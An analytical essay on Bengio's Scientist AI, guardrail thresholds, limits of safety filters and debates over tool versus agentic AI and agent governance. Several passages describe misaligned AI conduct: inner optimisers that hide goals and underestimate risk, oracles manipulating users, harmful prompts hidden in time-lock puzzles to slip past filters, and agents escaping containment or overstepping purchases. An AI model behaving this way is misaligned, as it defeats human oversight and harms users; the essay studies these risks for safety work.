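Scientist AI avoids this through consequence-invariant training. The developers fix the dataset in advance, and no part of the training may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, and it can model liars and thieves, but training scores its answers only by how closely they match the posterior.

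The formal version uses symmetry. It swaps two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as mirror images of the number line, and requires training to treat a Predictor and its swapped version identically. In the example, if a Predictor with this symmetry pulls the marker towards 5 on one side of zero, it must pull equally hard towards −5 on the other, so it cannot bring the marker to 5 from every starting point. It could still pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. They also say that the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour, so developers would have to build it into the training method.

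The rule also applies to developers, who may not choose between two versions of the Predictor by comparing how their forecasts fared after release. They can add later observations to a larger dataset for the next Predictor, but only as ordinary records. Companies routinely keep whichever version of a product their customers like best, and doing so with the Predictor would break at least the spirit of the rule.

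### Withholding risky answers

The Predictor does not release its own answers. A scaffold does, after a guardrail has compared two probabilities of some specified harm: one if the system gives the answer and one if it abstains. The comparison uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

rise in risk = log-odds(harm if the system answers) − log-odds(harm if it abstains)

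The scaffold withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose somebody asks about a dangerous chemical, and the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system abstains and 1% if it answers. The log-odds go from −6.91 to −4.60, a rise of about 2.3. The scaffold would withhold the answer with a threshold of 1 but release it with a threshold of 3, although harm has become ten times as likely. People have to set the threshold, and no theorem determines how much extra risk they should accept.

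Because the rule measures changes in risk in log-odds, it is strict about rare harms and lenient about likely ones. At a threshold of 1, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million, but releases one that raises it from 50% to 70%. This suits catastrophes, which are rare to begin with, but would work badly in a hospital ward. Bengio and colleagues also assume that staying silent is the cautious choice, and they say that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

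Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all stay below a threshold of 1. If the increases added up, they would raise the risk of harm from 0.1% to about 89%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use, but it leaves open how to divide that limit among individual answers.

The guardrail also helps with predictions that change what they predict. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. The 2026 paper instead requires a forecast that remains correct after publication. For example, a shaky bank might have a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If each percentage point in a published forecast frightens depositors enough to add 0.8 points to the risk, publishing a forecast of 10% would raise the risk to 18%, making the forecast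 wrong. The only forecast that stays correct is 50% (10 + 0.8 × 50), and publishing it makes failure five times as likely. This raises the log-odds of failure by 2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast.

When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold picks one by written criteria, such as which has the lowest risk of harm. The system as a whole is then choosing outputs for their consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and rely on auditors being able to read the criteria, whereas nobody can yet reliably read goals from a network's weights.

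### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Real training does not reach the ideal posterior. Many Predictors have about the same small error, and some of them might be dangerous. In the 2026 paper, a Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the limit for the whole period of use. The harms Bengio and colleagues consider include a system copying itself to an outside server and a single actor gathering too much power.

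Their safety bound is the product of two numbers, calculated after sorting all possible Predictors into groups with nearly equal training error. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. The second is the most by which training could multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is no greater than this product. For example, if in each group at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

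The proof is only a few lines long. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

The claim covers only harms that a Predictor could cause through very large errors or through many errors that fit together. One example is a mental health chatbot with the Predictor as its guardrail. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 critical conversation turns with each, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

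Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. The caveat matters because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that never learned how harm can build up slowly over a long conversation might misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason. If 1% of Predictors had this gap, the share of dangerous ones would be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000.

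An appendix gives a more careful version of the argument, based on geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. If there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for a certain harm, a random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length in those 100. The chance that it has 10% or more is below 10^−313, and a real system would face far more than 10,000 questions. But according to the appendix, this rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training penalty. Geometry alone cannot show whether they do in real networks.

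The argument that training would not multiply the share of dangerous Predictors depends on consequence-invariance. Nothing in the training signal indicates which Predictors would cause harm, so training could favour the harmful ones only by accident. Developers must also include the guardrail's safety questions in training, so that mistakes about harm add to the penalty.

Two further assumptions are that nobody chose the data or the prior to steer the outcome, and that the exact posterior is safe when it operates behind the guardrail. The bound also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the harm that would actually occur. The Predictor, the guardrail and the bound would all miss a poison that appears nowhere in the data.

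### Agency that nobody intended

A network might develop a goal even if training never rewards one. Researchers use the term inner optimiser for a process inside a network that pursues its own goal and gives good answers only while they serve that goal. An inner optimiser in the Predictor could give good answers for years and then underestimate the risk of the one plan that mattered to its goal.

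Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to leave traces. Either its aim would appear among the Explainer's statements, or the Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many related questions while keeping its explanations consistent. The training penalty discourages such underestimates because the Predictor's probabilities for the separate statements have to agree with one another and with its conclusion. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

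They concede that a network may contain information that never appears in its verbal explanations. Getting a model to reveal such information is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge, and the design solves it only in part. They argue that the safety bound doesn't require a full solution because it concerns the Predictor's outputs, not its internal beliefs. This is fair, but it means the safety case again depends entirely on the claim that coordinated errors are rare.

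### What a guardrail can miss

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) presents theorems about safety filters in general. Its main result concerns filters that screen prompts before a language model receives them. The result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a long computation to unlock. A harmful request inside such a puzzle can look like an ordinary prompt. A powerful model has time to unlock it, but a much faster filter does not. If time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

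They also prove that when it is hard to work out whether an answer is harmful, a filter that checks the model's answers can fail to separate harmful ones from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. A guardrail weaker than the agent it monitors can miss harmful prompts. According to TRT World, Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. They also argue that sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is to carry it out, so judging harm would itself require agency.

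The theorems show that some models, though not necessarily all, defeat every filter of a given kind, and Ball and colleagues describe their model's behaviour as contrived. Many harms are also easy to recognise. A guardrail does not need to break a code to detect that an agent is about to delete a hospital's backups. But a more cautious guardrail would still face the limit set by the theorems. If harmful and innocent prompts look the same, a guardrail that blocks everything suspicious will block the innocent ones too.

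One reason to keep the agent is that it does work a Predictor does not, such as writing the code or placing the orders. That is no longer a good reason if a scaffold around the Predictor can do the same work.

This is consistent with the safety bound, which covers the Predictor's own answers but not hostile queries or agents built around the Predictor. The theorems count against using Scientist AI to police other systems, but LawZero is pursuing that use first. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

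### From an argument to a working system

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge many gaps in their 2026 paper. They state what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm. They do not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions among several Predictors. The argument also leaves out misuse. An honest Predictor would give an accurate answer to somebody planning an attack, and an operator could remove the guardrail. Bengio has acknowledged that people could still use a safe method to do harm, and he wants strong governance alongside the technical work, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

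The biggest gap is in experimental evidence, as LawZero's research page lists no test of a trained Predictor. In the one experimental paper there, researchers disturbed the internal processing of one sentence in a text and tested whether ordinary language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence it was. The models often did so with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether models can notice that they are in training, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

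Bengio and colleagues propose tests. Researchers could train many Predictors from random starting points, group them by error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them. More simply, researchers could ask a Predictor the same question in both forms, "is X true?" and "did this source say X?", and check that it distinguishes between them. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

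Until such results arrive, confidence in the design depends on the argument. Bengio told Fortune that he had felt desperate about the risks three years earlier but was now convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. Infobae reports that a new line of work changed his mind, rather than any single finding.

Early products may not be built the way the argument requires. The 2026 paper says that developers should not start the Predictor from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, though it allows experiments that do so to compare the approaches. But at LawZero's launch, Bengio said that the organisation would use open-source models to train its system, TRT World reported. A guardrail that began as an ordinary language model might work well in practice, but the safety bound would not apply to it.

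In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio accepted that the proposal is more compatible with agents than he had conveyed. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a scaffold could combine the Predictor with an untrusted agent, and that the whole system might then be agentic even though the Predictor is not. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

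Bengio still worries about the agents that companies now build. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he wrote in September 2026 that agents had escaped containment and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. His revised proposal would let a system act only if people wrote its goals into code that others can inspect and a Predictor without goals checked each action. The safety bound covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety case for the full system to future work.

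## The case that useful AI will be agentic

Critics of non-agentic AI predict either that agents will outcompete it or that its users will turn it into an agent. Both predictions go back to a 2012 dispute over "tool AI", meaning AI built to inform a person who then decides and acts.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that was trying to give future AI benevolent goals. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, yet it only scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore.

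In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user the calculation, with likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can write the first and leave out the second. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this, and he expected that AI as capable as people would too.

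Karnofsky also answered an early version of the objection that intelligence needs action. A tool may need more data to score its options well, and gathering data is a kind of acting. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and tell the user what else to collect and why. Over time, people could stop reviewing the kinds of requests that had proved reliable, which is sensible engineering but can gradually turn a tool into an agent.

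Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess program's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. If the programmers insist on plans that users understand, the program has to choose explanations by predicting how each will affect the user, which is already a kind of steering. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice, since cars change their fuel mix without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

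The point about steering applies to programs that pick answers for their effects, and consequence-invariant training should prevent that. The DNA example is harder to answer, because someone who approves plans they can't check isn't deciding much, however the program was trained.

*Tools want to become agents* adds a smaller argument, that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, including the tool itself. If the clinic asks its chatbot for the cheapest way to keep medicines in stock, the best answer may be to let the chatbot do the ordering. The chatbot could give this advice because it is correct, without any desire for power.

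### Why agents may earn more

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen published the fullest version of the case in 2016 and has since updated it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents earn more than tool AIs because they need no person in the loop and, separately, that agents become more intelligent.

The economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process:

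overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose an order at the clinic takes ten minutes, five for the software and five for the nurse's approval. Making the software 100 times faster makes the whole process only about twice as fast, because the nurse still needs five minutes. Removing the nurse from the original process would double its speed, but removing the nurse once the software takes three seconds makes the process about 100 times faster. A business therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

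People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human mainly picked among moves suggested by several programs. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Humans now contribute little beyond preparing openings.

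Chess suits this argument unusually well because the score is clear and nobody gets hurt. Share trading is a more mixed example. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, whose trading software caused enormous losses in 2012, and explains that firms in that business cannot keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so staff struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. Knight Capital bore its own losses, but a clinic that wrongly removes its pharmacist from the process may harm patients, and the price of the agent will not include that harm. The economic claim is therefore a prediction about what businesses will do, and it can be right even where they would be wrong to do it. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

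Later writers have mostly restated the claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts a tool that follows the instruction "send this email" with an agent told to "increase customer satisfaction", and argues that competition favours the agent because real tasks require plans that change with circumstances. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that engineers may want a docile tool and still not get one, because AI tends to behave more like an agent as training makes it more effective. If that is right, a company could end up with an agent it did not choose to build.

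### Why agents may learn more

According to Gwern, even someone who only wants accurate answers should prefer an agent. His short proof is that an agent can always restrict itself to communicating, which makes it a tool, so the best agent never does worse than the best tool and does better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. It also compares only the best possible systems, so a developer with a fixed budget might still get a better forecaster by training one directly.

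Gwern is more persuasive about the value of choosing what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils, to within 0.1 of a degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need on the order of 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, starting at 50 degrees, it needs only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. The number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random, where ε is the acceptable error, but only to log(1/ε) when they are chosen. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem and argues that AI can gain from choosing at every level: which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the next network and which experiments to run.

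Some things are hard to learn without acting. A collection of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system trained only on those movements would be unlikely to learn how to hold a cup. Records of expert behaviour are also incomplete, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and the data never include what happens after one. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly through positions that no human game had contained.

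But much of this evidence is about making choices, and a system can choose without having a goal in the outside world. The laboratory's rule of testing the middle of the range is a fixed procedure, and following it requires no preference about where the vaccine spoils. Gwern counts a network's attention mechanism, which gives some words in a sentence more weight than others, as action. On that definition almost every modern network, including AlphaFold, has some agency, so showing that intelligence needs agency would not show whether it needs the dangerous kind.

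The history since 2016 also gives mixed support to Gwern's argument. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which his argument gave little reason to expect, but reinforcement learning has contributed much of the recent improvement. Gwern concedes that his approach is harder to implement, can need far more computation and may use data less efficiently. He also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

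### How a loop turns answers into actions

A question-answering system can become an agent without any further training. Suppose it has no goals or memory and only answers questions accurately. A short program can use it as follows:

1. A person writes down a goal G, such as "keep the clinic supplied".
2. The program describes the situation so far and lists the available actions.
3. It asks the system, "What would a capable agent with goal G do next?"
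4. It carries out the answer, for instance by emailing two suppliers.
5. It adds the result to the description and returns to step 3.

The system as a whole pursues the goal of getting amoxicillin over many steps, although no component has that goal. If one supplier stops replying, the next answer will take that into account. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses "oracle" for the component that answers a program's queries, and calls an oracle agentic if it has either goal-directed control or access to an environment. The loop adds both to the predictor. It is also close to what Codex already does, so releasing only a predictor does not prevent others from building an agent.

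Bengio described another version to Wiblin in an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. In this version, the program has the Predictor estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, rather than predict what an agent would do. If the Predictor gives 60% for the cheap supplier and 95% for the fast one, a single line of code can select the fast one.

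The second version has a clear advantage because it states the goal and the safety condition in words that people can inspect, whereas a system that predicts what a ruthless buyer would do will recommend ruthless actions, including lies. But choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success also favours plans that the Predictor has overestimated. Suppose the program compares 1,000 plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The plan that looks best will have an estimated chance of about 66%, although its true chance is still 50%. Estimates of harm have the same problem, because a program that searches widely for a safe-looking plan will tend to find one whose risk the Predictor has underestimated. A Predictor accurate enough to answer one question at a time may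 therefore not be accurate enough to run an agent.

### When the answer is itself an action

Some researchers argue that an oracle is an agent even without the loop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Google DeepMind team that includes the company's co-founder Shane Legg, accepts that a system could in theory be highly intelligent without being agentic, and cites Scientist AI as one proposal for such a system. But it argues that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent that acts through its text, though it has less control over events than an agent with more ways to act. Even if the oracle's only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world easier to predict and to manipulate its users into asking questions with predictable answers.

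Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, supports part of this. Gwern notes that many drivers follow its directions, and their choices change the traffic it is forecasting. Sometimes this slows everyone down. An answer that many people act on can change the situation it describes, even when they are free to ignore it.

An oracle can affect the world without steering it. The incentive that Genewein and colleagues describe arises only if an oracle benefits from accurate predictions about a future it can influence. A chatbot that keeps learning from its users' reactions could meet that condition, but the Predictor should not if its consequence-invariant training works as intended. The passage is therefore a good reason to distrust an "oracle" label on a product, but it does not refute the Predictor's design.

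Genewein and colleagues also predict economic pressure towards autonomy, because human feedback is slow and expensive in training and supervision. They conclude that AI may not need to be agentic to exceed human performance, but that the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. This is a judgement about incentives, and they do not measure the pressure. Google sells agents, so its researchers are well placed to see the demand but are not neutral.

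DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, made a similar prediction in May 2026. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said that people can see agents "really happening now" and can imagine how useful they will be in another year. He added that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". Developers therefore want agents for their own research as well as for sale, and a company that gave them up would build its next model more slowly. But Hassabis also called the coming year of agents a "practice run" for far more powerful systems and said that safety work needed to accelerate.

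### Separating the actor from the judge

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that Scientist AI would be outcompeted. They argue that ordinary code or people can take the actions, as long as the component that estimates truth and risk remains honest and has no goals.

The scaffold may search the web, query databases or run simulations, provided each use of a tool reduces the error on the current question. The results may enter the Predictor only as evidence, after facts have been separated from claims as they were in the training data. If the question is whether a compound damages the liver, the scaffold can look up past trials and add them to the evidence. It may not train the Predictor to get hospitals to run more trials by giving frightening estimates. If a learned component chooses which tool to use, its training must reward only better predictions.

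Making this reply means conceding most of the economic argument, as Bengio did when he told Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. The remaining proposal is a check that has no stake in the outcome and, unlike the nurse, can run at the speed of software. By Amdahl's law, an automatic check that takes one second slows a business much less than a human approval that takes five minutes, so competition would put less pressure on a company to remove it.

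The reply to the argument about intelligence is less complete. The rule allows a system to choose informative data, as in the vaccine example, if success is measured by better prediction. It rules out learning by trial and error in the world, with rewards for the results, because that would bring back the pressure to steer events. If that kind of learning turns out to be essential for the most valuable tasks, a company that follows the rule will fall behind one that doesn't. Nobody yet knows how large the gap would be, and the paper doesn't cover how to design a full agent.

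### Whether it could arrive in time

Wiblin asked Bengio why the leading companies are not investing in an honest predictor if it might also be more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to a new method would fall behind if the method failed. A company that was already behind might be more willing to take that risk, though neither man named one.

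LawZero cannot close the gap alone. When the interview appeared, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. A frontier model would cost billions, and even $1 billion is nearly 30 times what LawZero had raised. Bengio said the coming year or two would require a lot of engineering, more computing power and more staff. The theory paper came out in July 2026, but there was still no working system at that scale. Hassabis told Axios that over the same period all the leading labs were "quite focused" on AI that speeds up its own development. Bengio's most urgent request is that these labs not let AI they cannot trust design its successors.

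A guardrail for existing agents could be ready sooner, because it does not have to do the agents' work. LawZero could also reuse much of the data and many of the techniques behind current models. But if, as Bengio has said, the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, its cost will rise with every new generation of agents. The design probably has a realistic chance of mattering soon only if a large developer or a government adopts it, since LawZero is unlikely to outpace them.

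Bengio answered the worry about timing by saying that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable and that he sees no better path. That is a strong argument for funding the attempt, but a company deciding this year how much freedom to give its agents cannot count on the result.

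## The case for limiting and managing agents by degree

A company can give an agent some powers and withhold others, and several researchers and governments have proposed ways of deciding which to give. They disagree about how dangerous agents are. Some expect ordinary safeguards to be enough, while others would forbid the most capable agents.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the least alarmed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but remained under human control. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a phrase quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025).

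The argument depends on separating the invention of a method from its use. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, takes programming as his example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation, meaning a product built on it. Diffusion starts with early adoption, when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and continues with adaptation, when people change what they do to suit the technology. These stages move at different speeds. A software firm might turn a new model into a purchasing agent within months, but the clinic would still have to train its staff, consult its insurer and decide who signs for controlled drugs. Where errors could have serious consequences, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that use will lag decades behind capability because institutions and regulators slow diffusion.

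Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligent agents would escape control. *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. In a later essay on artificial general intelligence, they also deny that crossing any threshold of capability would have sudden effects. If they are right, an agent would not jump from ordering antibiotics to outwitting everyone who could cut off its access. Organisations would hand over important work slowly and would see the agent fail at smaller jobs first. A course page at Aalborg University summarises their conclusion as saying that existing institutions are enough to maintain human control. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, broadly the ability to withstand failures and recover from them.

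The point about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and power stations, but less so for individuals, who can install an agent in an evening. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as Telegram, launched with limited security controls, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. AI companies also use their own agents before their customers do, so caution at hospitals would not delay an agent escaping control inside one of those companies.

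Competition can also weaken the limits on agents. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a software firm that thinks its rival is using coding agents without supervision. The agents work quickly but occasionally write code with serious security flaws. The firm may copy its rival to avoid losing customers, and soon every firm's software is vulnerable, although each would have preferred to go more slowly.

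A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. People sometimes mistake their position for a general case against regulation.

### Risk that rises with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that more risks arise as people give up more control to an agent, and that development should stop short of the highest level of autonomy. They grade autonomy by how much of the program the model controls, rather than by the role left to the user, as Feng and colleagues do. The clinic examples in this table are illustrations.

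| Level | What the model decides | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The program displays the model's summary of the stock |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | The program alerts the nurse if the model judges stock to be low |
| Tool call | Which prepared tool to run, and with what inputs | The model fills in an order form with a drug and a quantity |
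| Multi-step agent | Which tools to run, when and how, and whether to continue | The agent compares suppliers, orders and chases missing boxes |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | The agent writes its own program to order from a supplier it had no tool for |

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, product case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judged that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. More autonomy could raise or lower efficiency, because it saves more time when the agent is accurate but leaves a longer chain of errors to fix when it isn't. They found no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms at the highest level of autonomy.

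They set the limit at new code because an agent with complete freedom to write and run it could override human control. That freedom also makes security harder. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches that developers did not foresee.

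This account of how risk grows is plausible, but it does not measure how much risk each level adds. The level alone can also mislead, because a multi-step agent with the clinic's bank details could do more damage than a fully autonomous one in a sealed sandbox with nothing valuable inside.

The proposal is also unclear about which agents it would stop. The paper's table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would cover most coding agents. The text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". Codex writes and runs code, but its own command tool does so inside a sandbox. Under the narrower definition, a well-confined coding agent would be acceptable, and the argument would be about how well the confinement works.

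Voluntary restraint may not last long either. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. By mid-2026 IMDA was listing technical standards for agentic commerce from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. These standards show that the companies are preparing for agents to take part in purchases, though not that agents now buy things without approval.

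### Forbidding a combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, would regulate systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. On the website for his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee that they are secure. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he described intelligence as matching or exceeding human performance, generality as working across many domains, and autonomy as pursuing goals independently.

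Aguirre's rule would allow systems with any two of the three properties. A protein-structure predictor is highly capable, but it is narrow and does not pursue goals. A chatbot can be capable and general as long as it only responds to requests, and a self-driving car can be capable and autonomous because it only drives. Aguirre wants companies to keep building this kind of tool AI, which he thinks could bring extraordinary benefits.

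Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, would object to full autonomy even in a narrow system. An autonomous weapon that could only find and attack targets might pass Aguirre's test because it lacks generality. He would presumably want other rules for weapons, since his test addresses the loss of human control over AI in general.

A harder problem is that a capable, general chatbot lacks only autonomy, which a short program can supply by repeatedly prompting it for the next step. A rule that covered only finished products would therefore leave the main component of a forbidden system freely available. Regulators could instead apply the rule to models, but they would then have to decide how easy it may be to turn a permitted model into an agent.

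Aguirre also needs to say how much of each property counts as "high", while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is a threshold at which the effects suddenly change. Both could be partly right, because a legal limit can be useful without marking a sudden change, as speed limits are. But Aguirre's case for an outright ban is much stronger if the combination is different in kind. His later essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people would still decide how much power to hand over.

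### Rules for organisations that use agents

An organisation that wants to use an agent needs more specific instructions. Shavit and colleagues made an early attempt to provide them in a 2023 OpenAI white paper. At the time, they wrote, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They presented their practices as a starting point and warned that these would not fully mitigate the risks of even the systems that existed then.

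Singapore's government launched a more detailed framework at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

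Shavit and colleagues propose that the user authorise any action too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. They also suggest that agents stop periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. IMDA similarly asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. It treats reversibility separately from importance. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer.

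IMDA distinguishes what an agent can access and do, which it calls the action-space, from the agent's autonomy. The clinic could let its agent read the stock records but not change them, and still leave it free to work out what is running low. This kind of limit is harder to set for agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser, because they can do nearly anything a person could do with them. Shavit and colleagues would bar certain actions entirely, possibly including controlling weapons. They would also let the user shut an agent down at any time, along with any other agents it had started.

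Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have trained the agent better, the company running it could have required approval, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and their white paper makes no firm recommendation about how to divide the responsibility, suggesting only that it depends on context. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using one sold as a consumer app. In the patient's case, more might fall on the app's maker.

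The Singapore framework leaves much of this division of duties to the organisation. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the framework recommends dividing duties among managers, product teams and security staff, and using contracts to set those of outside suppliers. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a user or a supervising agent, so that investigators can trace its actions.

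In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos applied these ideas when it replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before it is applied. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

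Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rate, so it is better evidence that a company can run such a scheme than that the scheme catches mistakes.

### Whether people can supervise agents

Most of these proposals rely at some point on a person noticing that an agent is about to do something wrong. Mitchell and colleagues end with an example of people catching a machine's error. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. Staff found that the alarm was false by comparing different warning systems.

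Those staff had other evidence to check, but a nurse who approves an order after reading the agent's explanation has much less. If the agent has misread the stock records, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake, and she will find it only by checking the shelf.

Repetition makes this harder. Suppose the agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The nurse will see a harmful request about once every five days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. At 20 seconds each, the approvals will take her more than an hour a day, and 20 seconds isn't long enough to check a delivery record or phone a supplier. If she checks every order properly, the agent will save her little or no time.

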